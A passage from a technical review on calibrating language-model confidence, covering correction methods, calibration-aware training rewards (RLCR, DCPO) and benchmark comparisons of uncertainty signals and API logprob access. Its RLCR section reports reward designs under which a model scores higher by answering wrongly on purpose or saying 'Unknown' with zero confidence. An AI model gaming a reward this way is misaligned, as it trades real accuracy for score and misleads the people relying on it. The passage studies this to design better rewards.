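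| Correction | ECE, MedMCQA (12 models) | ECE, MathQA (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.264 |
| Averaging over option orders | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| DACA | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| SupportCal | 0.051 | 0.057 |

SupportCal was better than DACA for all 12 models on MedMCQA, usually by a small margin. On MathQA, three of the seven models account for most of the improvement. Averaging over option orders, which needs no reference model, did about as well as DACA there and better than SupportCal for three models.

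A single temperature also has to serve both the questions on which a second model chooses the same answer and those on which it doesn't, although answers are more likely to be right when the models agree. Suppose 100 answers each have a corrected score of 0.70. The 70 on which the models agree are right 79% of the time, and the other 30 are right 49% of the time. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0, but the scores are too low for the first group and much too high for the second. *DiCal* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits separate temperatures for agreement and disagreement, and proposes a version of ECE that exposes such cancellations.

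For a disagreement, DiCal estimates the chance that the post-trained model is right as a product:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{one of the two answers is right}) \times P(\text{it is the post-trained model's} \mid \text{one is right})$$

The first factor is the total probability that the base model gives to the two answers. The second is the share of support that the post-trained model's answer has in the later layers, after the point where the two networks' predictions tend to separate sharply. If the base model gives the two answers 0.8 in total and the post-trained model's answer has 60% of the later support, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For Qwen3.5 9B on MMLU, DiCal reduced ECE from 0.138 to 0.007. An earlier version of the method, Dual-Align, had more varied results. It reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, but only from 0.113 to 0.092 for Qwen2.5 32B.

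Free-text answers have no shared options to compare. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the base model read the post-trained model's answer, and uses the average probability it gives the answer's tokens as the confidence score. This replaces the original score instead of rescaling it, so it can also change the ranking of answers. The table gives the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. WebQuestions and SQuAD are sets of factual questions.

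| Questions | Uncorrected | Base model's probabilities | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

Using the base model worked almost as well as using labeled data on TriviaQA and MMLU, but it removed only about half the error on the other three sets, probably because average token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the wording is. To avoid running a second model, Tan and colleagues trained a single linear layer to estimate the base model's final activations from those of the post-trained model. This version lowered ECE by an average of 35% compared with the best other methods that don't use labels, while the full version, which runs the base model, lowered it by 43%.

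Base models lose their good calibration when they reason before answering, so reasoning models need a different reference for correcting their scores. *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* (2026) uses agreement among the model's own answers. It samples many answers to unlabeled questions in advance and trains a small predictor to estimate how well they agree. Once trained, the predictor needs only one answer to a new question. Errors that the model repeats in most samples would still get a high score.

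### Corrections through the prompt

An early correction, contextual calibration, removes a preference that the prompt itself creates. Zhao and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for GPT-3, whose answers depended heavily on which solved examples the prompt contained and in what order. A program first runs the prompt with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference among the answers must then come from the prompt or the model's habits. The program divides the probabilities for a real input by these values and rescales them to add up to 1:

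$$c(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid \text{N/A})}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,/\,p(y' \mid \text{N/A})}$$

Suppose a model classifying reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 when the review is just "N/A" and 0.6 for a real review. Dividing each answer's probability for the real review by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". Rescaling these ratios to sum to 1 gives "negative" a probability of 0.61, so the answer changes. Holtzman and colleagues similarly divide by an answer's probability after a neutral prompt. But this correction doesn't address the general overconfidence of post-trained models. If the model has no preference between the two answers for "N/A", a probability of 0.98 stays at 0.98.

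Another change to the prompt targets a bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. When a model judges an answer, P(True) is higher if the answer is in the assistant's turn of the conversation than if the same answer is in the user's turn. The researchers call this ownership bias, but position in the conversation was enough to produce it, since the test put all four options of each question into the assistant's turn, including those the model would not have chosen. Flattery would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in what a user proposes.

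The remedy is to start a new conversation, present the model's answer as the user's, and ask the model whether it is correct. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of P(True) by an average of 0.098 across six models, with reductions ranging from 0.002 for Qwen3 4B to 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B. This closed about half the gap between the tuned models in chat format and the base models. The average reduction was 0.142 on GSM8K and 0.071 on TruthfulQA. For GPT-5.2, the reduction on MMLU was 0.077. Reductions on MMLU were larger for confidence that the models stated as a percentage (0.179) or in words (0.261).

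Any general lowering of confidence would produce part of this improvement, because three of the four options are wrong. But the effect was not uniform. Many wrong answers had a confidence of up to 0.6 in the assistant's turn and close to 0 in the user's turn, so moving the answers to the user's turn also helped to tell wrong answers from right ones. It did not remove the overconfidence, however. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was 198% to 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% with the answers in the user's turn.

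## Can calibration be trained into a model?

Developers can make calibration a goal of training instead of correcting a model's scores afterwards. Some methods train the probabilities of the answer tokens. Others teach the model to state its confidence as a number after the answer, and that number can become well calibrated while the token probabilities stay as extreme as before.

### A reward for honest confidence

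A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on confidence at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a scoring rule to it. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer.

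| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Stating 0.9 instead of 0.5 gains 0.24 if the answer is right and costs 0.56 if it is wrong, so it pays only when the answer has more than a 70% chance of being right. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

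The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model can get the highest possible score, 0, by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores at best −0.21 on average. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with only the Brier term, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. Log loss alone had the same effect.

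Some scoring rules can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly, even when combined with a reward for correctness. Tan and colleagues show that preventing this requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Log loss breaks this condition because its penalty for a right answer given with confidence near 0 has no limit. With 1 point for correctness and log loss of equal weight, a model scores higher by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the weight of the Brier term in RLCR creates the same incentive below 50%.

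They tested these rewards on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 2.0% |

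The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, as the theory predicts. But models don't always learn to exploit this loophole. The double Brier score did almost no harm on one set of math problems but reduced accuracy to zero on another.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, common sense, math and science.

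| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model with the correctness-only reward had an ECE equal to its error rate on both kinds of question, so it must have stated a confidence close to 1 almost every time. It is an easy baseline to beat because it wasn't trained to state its confidence. The classifier is a harder baseline because it is a second 7-billion-parameter network, which Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. RLCR used a single model and did slightly better than these two together.

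Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis of uncertainty that RLCR requires. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to responses that list several answers, each with its own confidence.

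RLCR's reward depends on the model's stated confidence but not on the probabilities of its answer tokens, so it does not directly train those probabilities to be calibrated. In the model trained only for correctness, the average answer-token probability had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. Its AUROC was 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. The token probabilities already ranked the answers well, and their main fault was that their values did not match how often the answers were correct.

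### Training the token probabilities

For multiple-choice questions, the log loss used in pre-training can be applied directly to the answer letter. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to recalibrate models after preference training. Its calibration-aware fine-tuning minimizes $-\ln p(y \mid x)$ for the correct letter $y$ on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. The table shows results on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets, with ECE computed on the chosen option.

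| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling depends on the measure and the model. When Xiao and colleagues averaged the error over all four options, temperature scaling was better for every model on these questions. On the unfamiliar ARC science questions, fine-tuning had a much lower chosen-option ECE for OLMo and Mistral, while temperature scaling was about as good for Llama and better for Vicuna. Fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what preference training had taught. A GPT-4 judge preferred the fine-tuned model's responses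 to the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons across models.

A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raised Llama's accuracy to 83.4%, but on ARC the second version was no more accurate than the first. To limit overconfidence, Xiao and colleagues sort the training answers into ten bins by confidence and add a penalty that pulls each top probability towards the accuracy of its bin. Llama's ECE was still 0.090. They argue that every type of model has an accuracy threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible, but they leave open how to find it.

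### Calibrating the decision after reasoning

Fine-tuning on the answer letter alone doesn't teach a model to reason. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep the accuracy gained from reasoning and still calibrate the model's confidence in its final decision token, such as "B" or "unsafe".

They first checked whether ordinary reward training could find calibrated responses to reinforce. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, and in at least 94% of the responses the decision token had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the reasoning for one question with reasoning from another that led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Because the decision token mostly repeats the conclusion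 of the reasoning, rewarding whole responses gives training almost no variation in confidence to select from.

Their method removes the decision token from the GRPO objective and gives it a separate log loss. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. The target for a wrong choice is no lower than this because a lower probability could make the model write a decision that contradicts its reasoning.

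This target leaves some overconfidence even if training succeeds completely. Suppose the model's decisions in some situation are right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options. The average target for the chosen option, and so its best probability under log loss, is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

With two options, decisions that are right 80% of the time would get a probability of 0.90.

The table averages results for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Yaldiz and colleagues trained them on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. The unfamiliar test was OpenBookQA for models trained on CommonsenseQA and XSTest for models trained on OpenAI Moderation. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

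| Test | Fine-tuning without reasoning | GRPO | GRPO with decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 | 78.4%, 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 | 92.5%, 0.030 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 | 88.9%, 0.076 |
| XSTest | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 | 85.4%, 0.103 |

The decision loss cut GRPO's calibration error by about a third on three tests and by more on OpenBookQA, with little or no loss of accuracy. Plain fine-tuning was still better calibrated on the other three. On OpenAI Moderation, the formula predicts an ECE of 0.05 to 0.06 from the target alone, which would account for most of the remaining error.

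### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues, who tracked rising confidence during GRPO training, argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration works against itself. Write $R$ for the correctness of a sampled response, $\phi$ for its confidence, $c$ for the average confidence on a question and $\ell$ for the calibration loss. They derive the alignment between the direction that improves accuracy and the direction that improves calibration:

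$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

For an overconfident model, lowering $c$ would reduce the loss, so the derivative is positive. If correct responses also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the alignment is negative. Training for accuracy then makes correct responses more common, which raises the average confidence when it should fall.

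The derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but training changes it. Suppose a model is right in 40% of samples, with a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.84, a gap of 0.44. If accuracy rises to 50%, average confidence rises to 0.85. The gap grows to 0.45 if measured against the old accuracy, but the actual gap shrinks to 0.35. As long as right and wrong responses keep their confidence levels, average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy, so the conflict in the formula disappears once accuracy is allowed to change. This argument doesn't apply to token probabilities, because training also changes the confidence of each response.

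A combined reward can still interfere with learning by giving good reasoning little credit when the model's stated confidence is low. Under RLCR, a right answer receives $2q$ more reward than a wrong one with the same stated confidence $q$, which is a difference of 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the spread of rewards in each group.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the correctness reward. The tokens of the stated confidence receive

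$$-\,\bigl|\,q - [\lambda \bar R + (1-\lambda) R\,]\,\bigr|$$

where $\bar R$ is the share of right answers among the eight responses sampled for that question and $\lambda$ is a weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and six of eight right, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones should state a confidence of 0.75, but the reward is highest at 0.875 because the average absolute error is smallest at the median target. Ma and colleagues assume a proper scoring rule in their proof that DCPO leads to the right confidence, so the proof doesn't cover the reward they used.

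The measured results were nevertheless good. The table averages five sets of math problems for Qwen3 8B.

| Training | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | Stated | 57.3% | 0.258 |

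DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench v5, GRPO had an accuracy of 32.0% and an ECE of 0.393, compared with 26.7% and 0.231 for RLCR and 31.4% and 0.223 for DCPO. About three quarters of RLCR's accuracy loss in math came from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's.

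Later tests give little support to a general conflict between accuracy and calibration. Tan and colleagues found that training with RLCR's reward gave accuracy close to that of the correctness-only reward on three of their datasets and about two points lower on the fourth, a set of hard math problems. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3 8B with each reward and found RLCR at least as accurate. Their training procedure differed from Ma and colleagues', so the loss of accuracy may depend on details of the training.

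### Starting confidence and unfamiliar tasks

Wang and colleagues trained on math problems and tested on eight math benchmarks and eight unfamiliar ones, mostly factual questions. In the table, "preparation" means an extra stage of fine-tuning before the reward training.

| Training | Accuracy, math | ECE, math | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
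| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| Preparation, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |
| Preparation, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 |

Both methods transferred only partly. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, RLCR's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.311. Giving every answer a confidence of 44%, the average accuracy, would have produced a better score of 0.246, though nobody would know that accuracy in advance.

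Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence that models state before reward training. Three models from different developers stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reward training learns only from what the model samples. If the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the reward changes the logit of that choice in proportion to

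$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all choices. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.40. If it states 0.40 in 2% of samples, the push towards that value is 0.006. If it states each value half the time, the push is 0.076, about 13 times as strong.

Their preparation stage, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence values the model states. They sample 50 responses to each training question and replace each response's stated confidence with the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that are correct and the correctness of that response. They then choose the same number of examples for each confidence value from 0 to 1. They train the model on both the reasoning and the confidence in correct responses, but only on the confidence in wrong ones, so that it doesn't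 learn to imitate bad solutions.

Preparation lowered ECE for all five reward methods tested, on both math and unfamiliar tasks. It reportedly also improved the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement among samples. Fine-tuning alone was not enough, as ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.255 and AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding reward training with RLCR afterwards raised AUROC to 0.713. Even the best combination had an ECE of about 0.17 on unfamiliar tasks.

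## Which signal works best, and what does it cost?

Most of the studies described so far used different questions, models and marking rules, so their figures can't be compared directly to choose a signal. In the few studies that computed several scores for the same answers, agreement among samples is usually the best calibrated, but it takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. Among the scores that need only one answer, the best one depends on the model and on what the score is used for.

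### Four signals on the same answers

The largest such test is in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026). It comes from the same project as the option-letter results described earlier, in which most instruction-tuned models were polarized. The researchers took 250 questions from each of MMLU, the easy and hard parts of ARC, GPQA, GSM8K, SVAMP, SciQ (school science) and SciBench (college-level science). Seven instruction-tuned models and five reasoning models generated ten responses to each prompt, for a total of 685,000. For multiple-choice questions, each prompt showed one option and asked the model to reason about whether that option was correct, so option order could not matter.

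They scored every response by answer frequency, P(True), claim-conditioned probability (CCP) and a probability that the model stated as a number. They left out semantic entropy, partly because it takes a lot of compute on long answers. To compute answer frequency, they counted multiple-choice responses as agreeing if they gave the same verdict on an option, and GSM8K and SVAMP responses as agreeing if their final numbers were equal. On SciBench, where answers have physical units, they used Llama 3.3 70B to group equivalent answers.

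Answer frequency was the only score that rose with accuracy across models and tasks. P(True) was close to 1 for most responses in several models and had no meaningful relation to correctness. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and was uninformative for all the instruction-tuned models. It was somewhat more informative for reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on GPQA and SciBench. CCP fell towards 0 because it multiplies together the scores for every token. The average MMLU response had 838 tokens, so a score of 0.99 for each token would give a product of about 0.0002.

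However, the multiple-choice format makes answer frequency look better calibrated than it is. If eight of ten responses reject an option and two accept it, the eight get a score of 0.8 and the two get 0.2. Whenever the eight are right, the two are wrong, so accuracy at 0.2 is always 1 minus the accuracy at 0.8. If the majority were right 80% of the time whatever its size, accuracy would be 20% at every score below 0.5 and 80% at every score above it. The correlation between score and accuracy, one of the study's measures of calibration, would then be 0.90, even though the size of the majority didn't predict whether it was right. Frequency also tracked accuracy on the arithmetic questions, which don't have this symmetry.

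### Eighty models, one answer each

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro questions and compared three confidence scores that need only one response. Two were the geometric mean of the token probabilities and a number from 0 to 100 that the model generated. For the third, Llama 4 Maverick rated how certain the response sounded, with the number removed, from words such as "probably" and "might". Averaged over the models, this rating of hedging language was about 10% better than the next-best score on both ECE and AUROC.

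The average hides large differences between models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, tokens | ECE, number | ECE, hedging | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, number | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 26.3% | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 72.2% | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.183 | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.729 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
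| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 84.1% | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |

Twenty-two of the models with token-probability scores were right more than 70% of the time. Among these, hedging had the lower ECE for 12 and token probabilities for 10. Hedging had the higher AUROC for 15, and the seven exceptions were all reasoning models. Much of hedging's overall lead therefore came from weaker models. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of doubt. The judge tended to give these responses low confidence, and many were wrong, so its score partly reflected failures to follow instructions.

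The judge also saw the question and the answer. Its instructions were to rate only how certain the response sounded, but a capable model may give a lower rating to an answer it recognizes as wrong. Tao and colleagues checked that its ratings rose in the right order from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", a check they describe as small.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

Tao and colleagues left sampling out of their main comparison because of the computation it requires, and because they wanted the uncertainty of one particular response. Müller and colleagues didn't test judged hedging. Tao's study therefore identifies a good score for a single response, and Müller's supports sampling when there is enough compute to generate several.

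In a smaller experiment, Tao and colleagues compared both kinds of score. They sampled ten more answers from each post-trained Qwen3 model and counted how many matched the original answer.

| Score | ECE, 0.6B | ECE, 8B | ECE, 32B | AUROC, 0.6B | AUROC, 8B | AUROC, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.579 | 0.363 | 0.149 | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.688 |
| Stated number | 0.663 | 0.320 | 0.228 | 0.526 | 0.712 | 0.689 |
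| Judged hedging | 0.356 | 0.299 | 0.218 | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.705 |
| Agreement with ten samples | 0.334 | 0.226 | 0.082 | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.817 |

Agreement had the lowest ECE at all seven model sizes. It also had the highest AUROC from 8 billion parameters up, but hedging ranked answers better in the three smaller models. Even agreement was far from calibrated for the smaller models.

The two studies disagree about how informative a model's stated confidence is. Müller and colleagues found it uninformative for Llama 4 Scout, as for every other instruction-tuned model they tested, while Tao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.700 for the same model. The difference may come from the tasks, since the model rated its verdict on a single option in one study and its choice among up to ten options in the other.

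### The benchmark in the 2026 review

Abbasli and colleagues added a benchmark to their systematic review, which a journal accepted in August 2026. The benchmark covers open questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and Natural Questions. Its main scores are the average likelihood of the answer and the model's stated confidence, which the model chose from a scale of seven phrases. The researchers converted these phrases to numbers, such as 0.70 for "high" and 1 for "very high". The table gives results for Natural Questions when the models reasoned before answering.

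| Model | ECE, likelihood | ECE, phrase | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.186 | 0.520 | 0.560 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.215 | 0.097 | 0.652 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.487 | 0.294 | 0.644 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.365 | 0.644 | 0.602 |

The phrases were better calibrated than likelihood for the three small models and much worse for GPT-4o, while likelihood ranked answers slightly better for three of the four models. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE for Llama and Mistral on these questions, about 0.02 to 0.03, but it did not consistently rank answers better on TriviaQA. Its ECE depends on how the researchers converted entropy to a confidence score.

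This benchmark is weaker evidence than the other two because of how it marks answers. It counts an answer as correct if its BLEU score, a machine-translation measure of word overlap with the reference, is at least 0.3. BLEU penalizes long answers. When GPT-4 reasoned first, its average BLEU on TriviaQA fell from 0.721 to 0.051, mostly because its answers were longer, not worse.

The TruthfulQA results have a further problem. After temperature scaling, Mistral had a Brier score of 0.007 and an AUROC of 0.554. With a ranking that close to chance, the Brier score could be so low only if practically all the answers received the same grade. The AUROC therefore depends on the few answers with the other grade, and the low calibration error shows little more than that the confidence scores had moved close to the value for the common grade (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

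### Ranking answers or setting a threshold

Selecting the most doubtful answers for review requires only discrimination, but checking every answer below a fixed confidence threshold also requires calibration. If an undetected error costs 20 times as much as a check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 5%, which corresponds to a calibrated confidence below 0.95.

For GPT-4.1, a different score is better for each of these two uses. In Tao and colleagues' test, the stated number ranked answers better than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.748 against 0.684, but its ECE was more than twice as high. If that calibration error was all overconfidence, the model's stated confidence averaged 0.97 while 79% of its answers were right. A threshold of 0.95 would then leave many wrong answers unchecked. Token probabilities were better calibrated, though this may be partly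 due to the coincidence described earlier, that fluent text often has an average token probability close to a model's accuracy.

The contrast is more extreme in Abbasli and colleagues' results. After Platt scaling, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing. Its Brier score of 0.249 is almost exactly what it would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. GPT-4's uncorrected likelihoods had a much higher ECE of 0.101, but their AUROC of 0.789 made them far more useful for choosing which answers to check. Platt scaling raised GPT-4's ECE to 0.232 and left its AUROC unchanged.

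With enough labelled answers from the intended task, the score with the better AUROC is usually the better starting point, because recalibration can fix a score's scale but rarely its ranking. Without those labels, or when the questions will change, the original calibration matters more, because a correction fitted on one set of questions often fails on another.

### Runs, samples and labels

The model produces token probabilities as it generates the answer, so they need no extra computation. Stating a confidence number adds a few tokens. P(True) adds one run, in which the model reads the answer and produces one token. Judging how much an answer hedges adds a run of a second model, and CCP adds the runs of its entailment model.

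Sampling takes far more compute when responses are long. In Müller and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 949 tokens per response on GPQA, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B averaged 6,827. Ten responses took about 9,500 and 68,000 tokens respectively. The researchers halved the number of GPQA responses for one large reasoning model because of the cost. Samples can run in parallel, so ten need not take ten times as long, and Cole and colleagues got much of the benefit from three to five samples. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers.

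None of these scores strictly requires labelled answers, although P(True) worked much better with 20 solved examples in the prompt. Recalibration and conformal prediction do require labelled answers, typically dozens to hundreds, to the same kind of question. Once the threshold is set, conformal prediction adds almost no computation beyond that needed for its underlying score.

Abbasli and colleagues suggest first scoring every answer with a method that needs little compute, then running a more compute-intensive check only on the doubtful ones. If 20% of questions get nine more samples, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 responses per question instead of 10. However, wrong answers that score high on the first test skip the second check.

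### Which services return token probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole next-token distribution, although standard software often reports only the top 20 tokens. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, Müller and colleagues found no option letter among the top 20 on any of 25,316 questions, so they had no score to evaluate.

Commercial services return less. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token and up to five alternatives. The limit later rose to 20, which Abbasli and colleagues report for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms that a request for 20 worked with GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without a shutdown date.

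OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't return token probabilities. A forum post, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. According to another, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this has been true of every OpenAI reasoning model since o1-preview. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do return the probabilities when reasoning is switched off, as a developer describes in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, but not when the reply must follow a fixed data format. This is inconvenient for classification, where developers often want both the probabilities and a fixed format.

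J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Tao and colleagues had no token-probability scores for the three Claude models they tested, and note that DeepSeek's service did not return valid ones. Most of this evidence comes from users, and support has changed between versions of the same model family, so it doesn't establish whether later models will return log-probabilities.

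For commercial reasoning models, the choice is therefore often between sampling and verbalized confidence. Not having the answer's token probabilities matters less for these models than for others, because after a long chain of reasoning those probabilities are often close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

### The signals compared

The costs below are in addition to writing one answer.

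| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | What it measures | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Token probabilities | None | Preference among listed options | Polarization |
| Mean token probability | Token probabilities | None | How predictable the text is | Depends on wording |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short run | The model's judgment of an answer | Favors the model's own answers |
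| Answer frequency | Text | About 3 to 10 samples | How often the model gives an answer | Repeated errors |
| Semantic entropy | Text | About 10 samples and grouping | Spread over different meanings | Repeated errors |
| Prediction-set size | Any score for each candidate | Labelled questions | Candidates needed for a chosen coverage | Depends on the score and error rate |
| Stated number | Text | A few tokens | The confidence the model reports | Clusters at high values |
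| Judged hedging | Text | One run of a second model | How certain the answer sounds | Depends on the judge |
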